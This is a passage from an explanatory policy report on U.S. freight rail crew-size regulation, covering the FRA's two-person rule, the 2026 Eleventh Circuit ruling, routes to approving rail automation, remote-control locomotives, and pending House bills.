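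The railroad also says an alerter could stand in for the conductor if the engineer became incapacitated. The unions call this "simply impossible" because an alerter cannot give first aid or talk to emergency workers. They are right that it cannot care for the engineer, but it does deal with the danger to everyone else by stopping the train. The added risk to the engineer depends on how quickly the conductor could reach the cab.

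The letter also says that freight trains need two people in the cab, which is more than the federal rule requires. A second person riding elsewhere on the train can't see the signals ahead or notice that the engineer is falling asleep, so the rule does more to keep someone available for work on the ground than to keep a second person watching the track.

Much of the remaining evidence consists of individual accounts. One former engineer told the FRA about a young child on the track. The train's horn and bell both failed, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and warned the child in time. Another commenter said an ambulance would have waited much longer at a blocked crossing without a second crew member. Such accounts show that a second person can save a life, but not how often this happens or whether a conductor in a truck would do as well.

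### What the railroads' record can show

The railroads and their supporters answer that one-person trains have a good record. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* says that these crews "have been operating safely." *NTUF Amicus Florida East Coast Railway v Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), a court brief from its sister organization, the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, cites a 2015 industry study of the safety and economics of one-person crews. In 2019, the FRA said it knew of no accident on a one-person train that a second person could have prevented, but that it still could not tell which crew size was safer.

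A clean record on a small railroad is weak evidence that one-person crews are safe, because such accidents are rare. At the rates the four large railroads reported in 2007 and 2008, violations led to about one accident per 68 million miles. If one-person crews doubled that rate to one per 34 million miles, a short line that ran 100,000 train-miles a year would have one about every 340 years.

Ruling out a doubling takes a great deal of traffic. If the rate had doubled, the chance of running 102 million miles without an accident would be:

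e^(−102/34) = e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

So it would take about 100 million accident-free miles to be 95 percent confident that the rate had not doubled. One-person operations on small American railroads would probably need many years to reach that total. Their trains may also run more slowly and on quieter track than a Class I railroad's, which would make their record a poor guide to busy main lines.

The FRA's statistics are no better. In 2024, the agency pointed out that some trains were now nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. But the Class I railroads ran their main-line trains with at least two people, so smaller crews cannot explain any rise on those railroads. The rate has also fallen since then, and the industry's figures imply a drop of about a fifth in 2025 alone.

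In 2016, the NTSB asked the FRA to record how many people were in the controlling cab at the time of an accident, because the FRA's accident form showed only how many were on the train. Without a count of people in the cab, it is hard to study whether a second person there makes a difference.

### What the court decided

With so little evidence on either side, the lawsuit over the 2024 rule was largely about who had to prove what. Six railroads and two trade associations sued, arguing that the FRA was "locking the American rail industry into the past," according to Railway Age's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*. The government replied that the railroads wanted to drop the second crew member whenever they saw fit, without first showing that it was safe.

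On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule two to one. The majority held that the FRA did not need statistical proof and could act before accidents happened, because Congress had told it to treat safety as the highest priority. The majority also accepted the agency's reasons, which included longer trains, research on how engineers and conductors work together, and uncertainty about PTC so soon after its introduction.

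In dissent, Judge Branch objected that the FRA had reversed its 2019 position using largely the same research. The agency had not named any accident caused by having one person instead of two. It had also left labor costs out of its estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years.

The dissent has a point about costs. The FRA reasoned that railroads already using two people would pay nothing extra, but if the rule stops a railroad from cutting its crews, the wages it would have saved are a cost. If no railroad would have cut its crews, the rule does little for safety. The majority answered that a railroad can still make the savings if it shows that one person is as safe as two. That is reasonable if the FRA grants approvals in practice, so the slow progress of the first petitions matters more.

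The industry also warned that the rule would shift freight from rail to road as trucks become automated. A study it commissioned estimated that automation would eventually save trucking companies about 29 percent. The second crew member can add only a little to railroads' disadvantage, because an average freight train weighs as much as 150 to 250 trucks loaded to the usual 80,000-pound limit, and the extra wage is spread over all that weight.

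The Trump administration defended the rule, although it dates from the Biden administration and the FRA is otherwise trying to cut regulation. The FRA's deputy administrator said the agency had to remove ten rules for each new one, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). The engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for the victory.

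The rule was still in force two days after the decision, according to the eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), and the railroads do not appear to have asked the court to rehear the case. A later administration could still propose to repeal the rule, because the majority found only that the FRA had explained itself reasonably, not that two people are safer than one. It would have to give its reasons and deal with the safety comments this time. Railroads might gain less from repeal than they expect. The FRA expects its rule to override state laws on crew size, so without it railroads could face different minimums in different states, and they would still have to follow their labor agreements.

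### How more automation could win approval

The FRA wrote its older regulations assuming that a person would operate the train, though it did not state this explicitly. A railroad that wants to automate more of the work can change its PTC system with the agency's approval, seek a waiver, or ask for new rules.

**Changing PTC.** Each host railroad has a PTC safety plan that explains why its system is safe. To make certain changes to the system, the railroad has to ask the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to amend the plan. The FRA revised this procedure in 2021 because it expected railroads to keep improving PTC after installing it.

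PolicyRisk's *Twenty-One Railroads Seek Approval for a Train-Safety Software Update* (2025) describes a typical case. On July 25, 2025, 21 host railroads jointly asked to adopt version 6.5.5.0 of their onboard software, which would change how crews interact with the system. The FRA took comments until August 21 and could approve the request, attach conditions or refuse it. The outcome is unclear. A joint request makes sense because crews need the system to behave the same way on every company's track.

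Railroads could probably also amend their safety plans to make larger changes, such as adopting Enhanced Overlay PTC or adding a link that lets PTC brake for hazards reported by sensors. But amending the plan would not allow smaller crews, because a separate rule covers crew size.

The FRA can waive particular regulations for a railroad that makes a safety case. To run a train with nobody aboard, a railroad would need a waiver of the two-person rule as well as any permission its technology required.

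Parallel Systems, a Los Angeles company whose self-propelled freight cars could make it cheaper to send small shipments by rail, needed a waiver of some safety rules for its tests in Georgia. The FRA granted the waiver over the objections of several unions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company had still not solved its problems at road crossings as of August 2026. The waiver covers only tests on one short route, so it is far from approval for general service.

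Intramotev, based in St. Louis, Missouri, has taken a smaller step with its remote-controlled cars at mines in Michigan. A person still controls the cars, and a mine has fewer of the hazards that Parallel Systems faces, so the project is weak evidence of how the FRA would treat automated cars on a public main line.

Waivers can also provide data that is missing from the dispute over crew size. In December 2025, the FRA allowed railroads to inspect some track by eye less often if they also measured it with automated equipment. The waiver lasts up to five years, and railroads must meet performance requirements and report their results. Opponents say that the automated vehicles cannot detect most of the defects that human inspectors find. If the FRA granted a waiver for one-person trains with similar reporting requirements, railroads could report how often PTC failed, how often the engineer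 needed help and how long help took to arrive.

**New rules.** A railroad can also petition the FRA to rewrite a regulation. This takes longer than a waiver because the agency has to propose the change and consider comments, but the new rule applies to everyone and does not expire. It could be performance-based, like the PTC rule.

The FRA would find it difficult to write a safety standard for driverless trains. A natural standard is "at least as safe as a crew", but nobody has measured how reliably crews notice people on the track or how many accidents they prevent. The FRA would have to collect those figures or choose a standard without them.

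### Remote control

Railroads already move locomotives by remote control, mostly to sort cars in yards. Federal rules limit these movements to 15 mph, so a 100-mile trip would take almost seven hours.

According to the Congressional Research Service, remote-controlled locomotives were involved in about 25 percent of yard accidents in 2025, 13 percent of all accidents, and less than 1 percent of main-line accidents. The main-line figure is probably low because railroads use little remote control there. The yard figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the yard switching these locomotives do. Their accident rate would be half that of other locomotives if they did 40 percent of the switching, but three times that of other locomotives if they did 10 percent.

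A 2006 FRA report compared accident rates with and without remote control, using data from December 2003 to December 2004. Remote control had a higher accident rate across all railroads, but about the same rate on the large railroads that used it most. Those railroads' greater experience with remote control may explain the difference. The data are now more than 20 years old, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require railroads to publish more.

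The FRA is also paying for research on remote-controlled switching outside yards with no crew in the controlling cab. Similarly, Union Pacific plans to combine remote control with energy management. At 15 mph, remote control could help a train pick up and drop off cars along its route, but using it to drive trains between cities would require a rule change.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the House would take some of these decisions away from the FRA. The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a large transportation bill, would write the two-person minimum into law, so the FRA could no longer repeal it. Railroads could then run one-person trains only under whichever exceptions Congress kept.

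The same bill would require the Secretary of Transportation to consider performance objectives when writing or revising rail safety rules. This fits poorly with the bill's two-person crew minimum, which prescribes a method. Performance-based rules are meant to let a railroad use one person and better equipment if it can show that this is as safe.

The Remote Control Locomotives Safety Improvement Act (H.R. 9409) would restrict automation more directly. It would ban remote control on main lines, require a human engineer in the controlling cab of any train outside a yard, and limit the FRA's power to waive the engineer requirement. Self-propelled cars like Parallel Systems' could not comply without a locomotive, so the bill could keep them out of service even if the company solved its problems at crossings. Ordinary freight trains could still use PTC and automatic driving software, but they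 could not run unattended.

By August 5, 2026, a committee had voted to send H.R. 8870 to the full House, while H.R. 9409 had only been introduced. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
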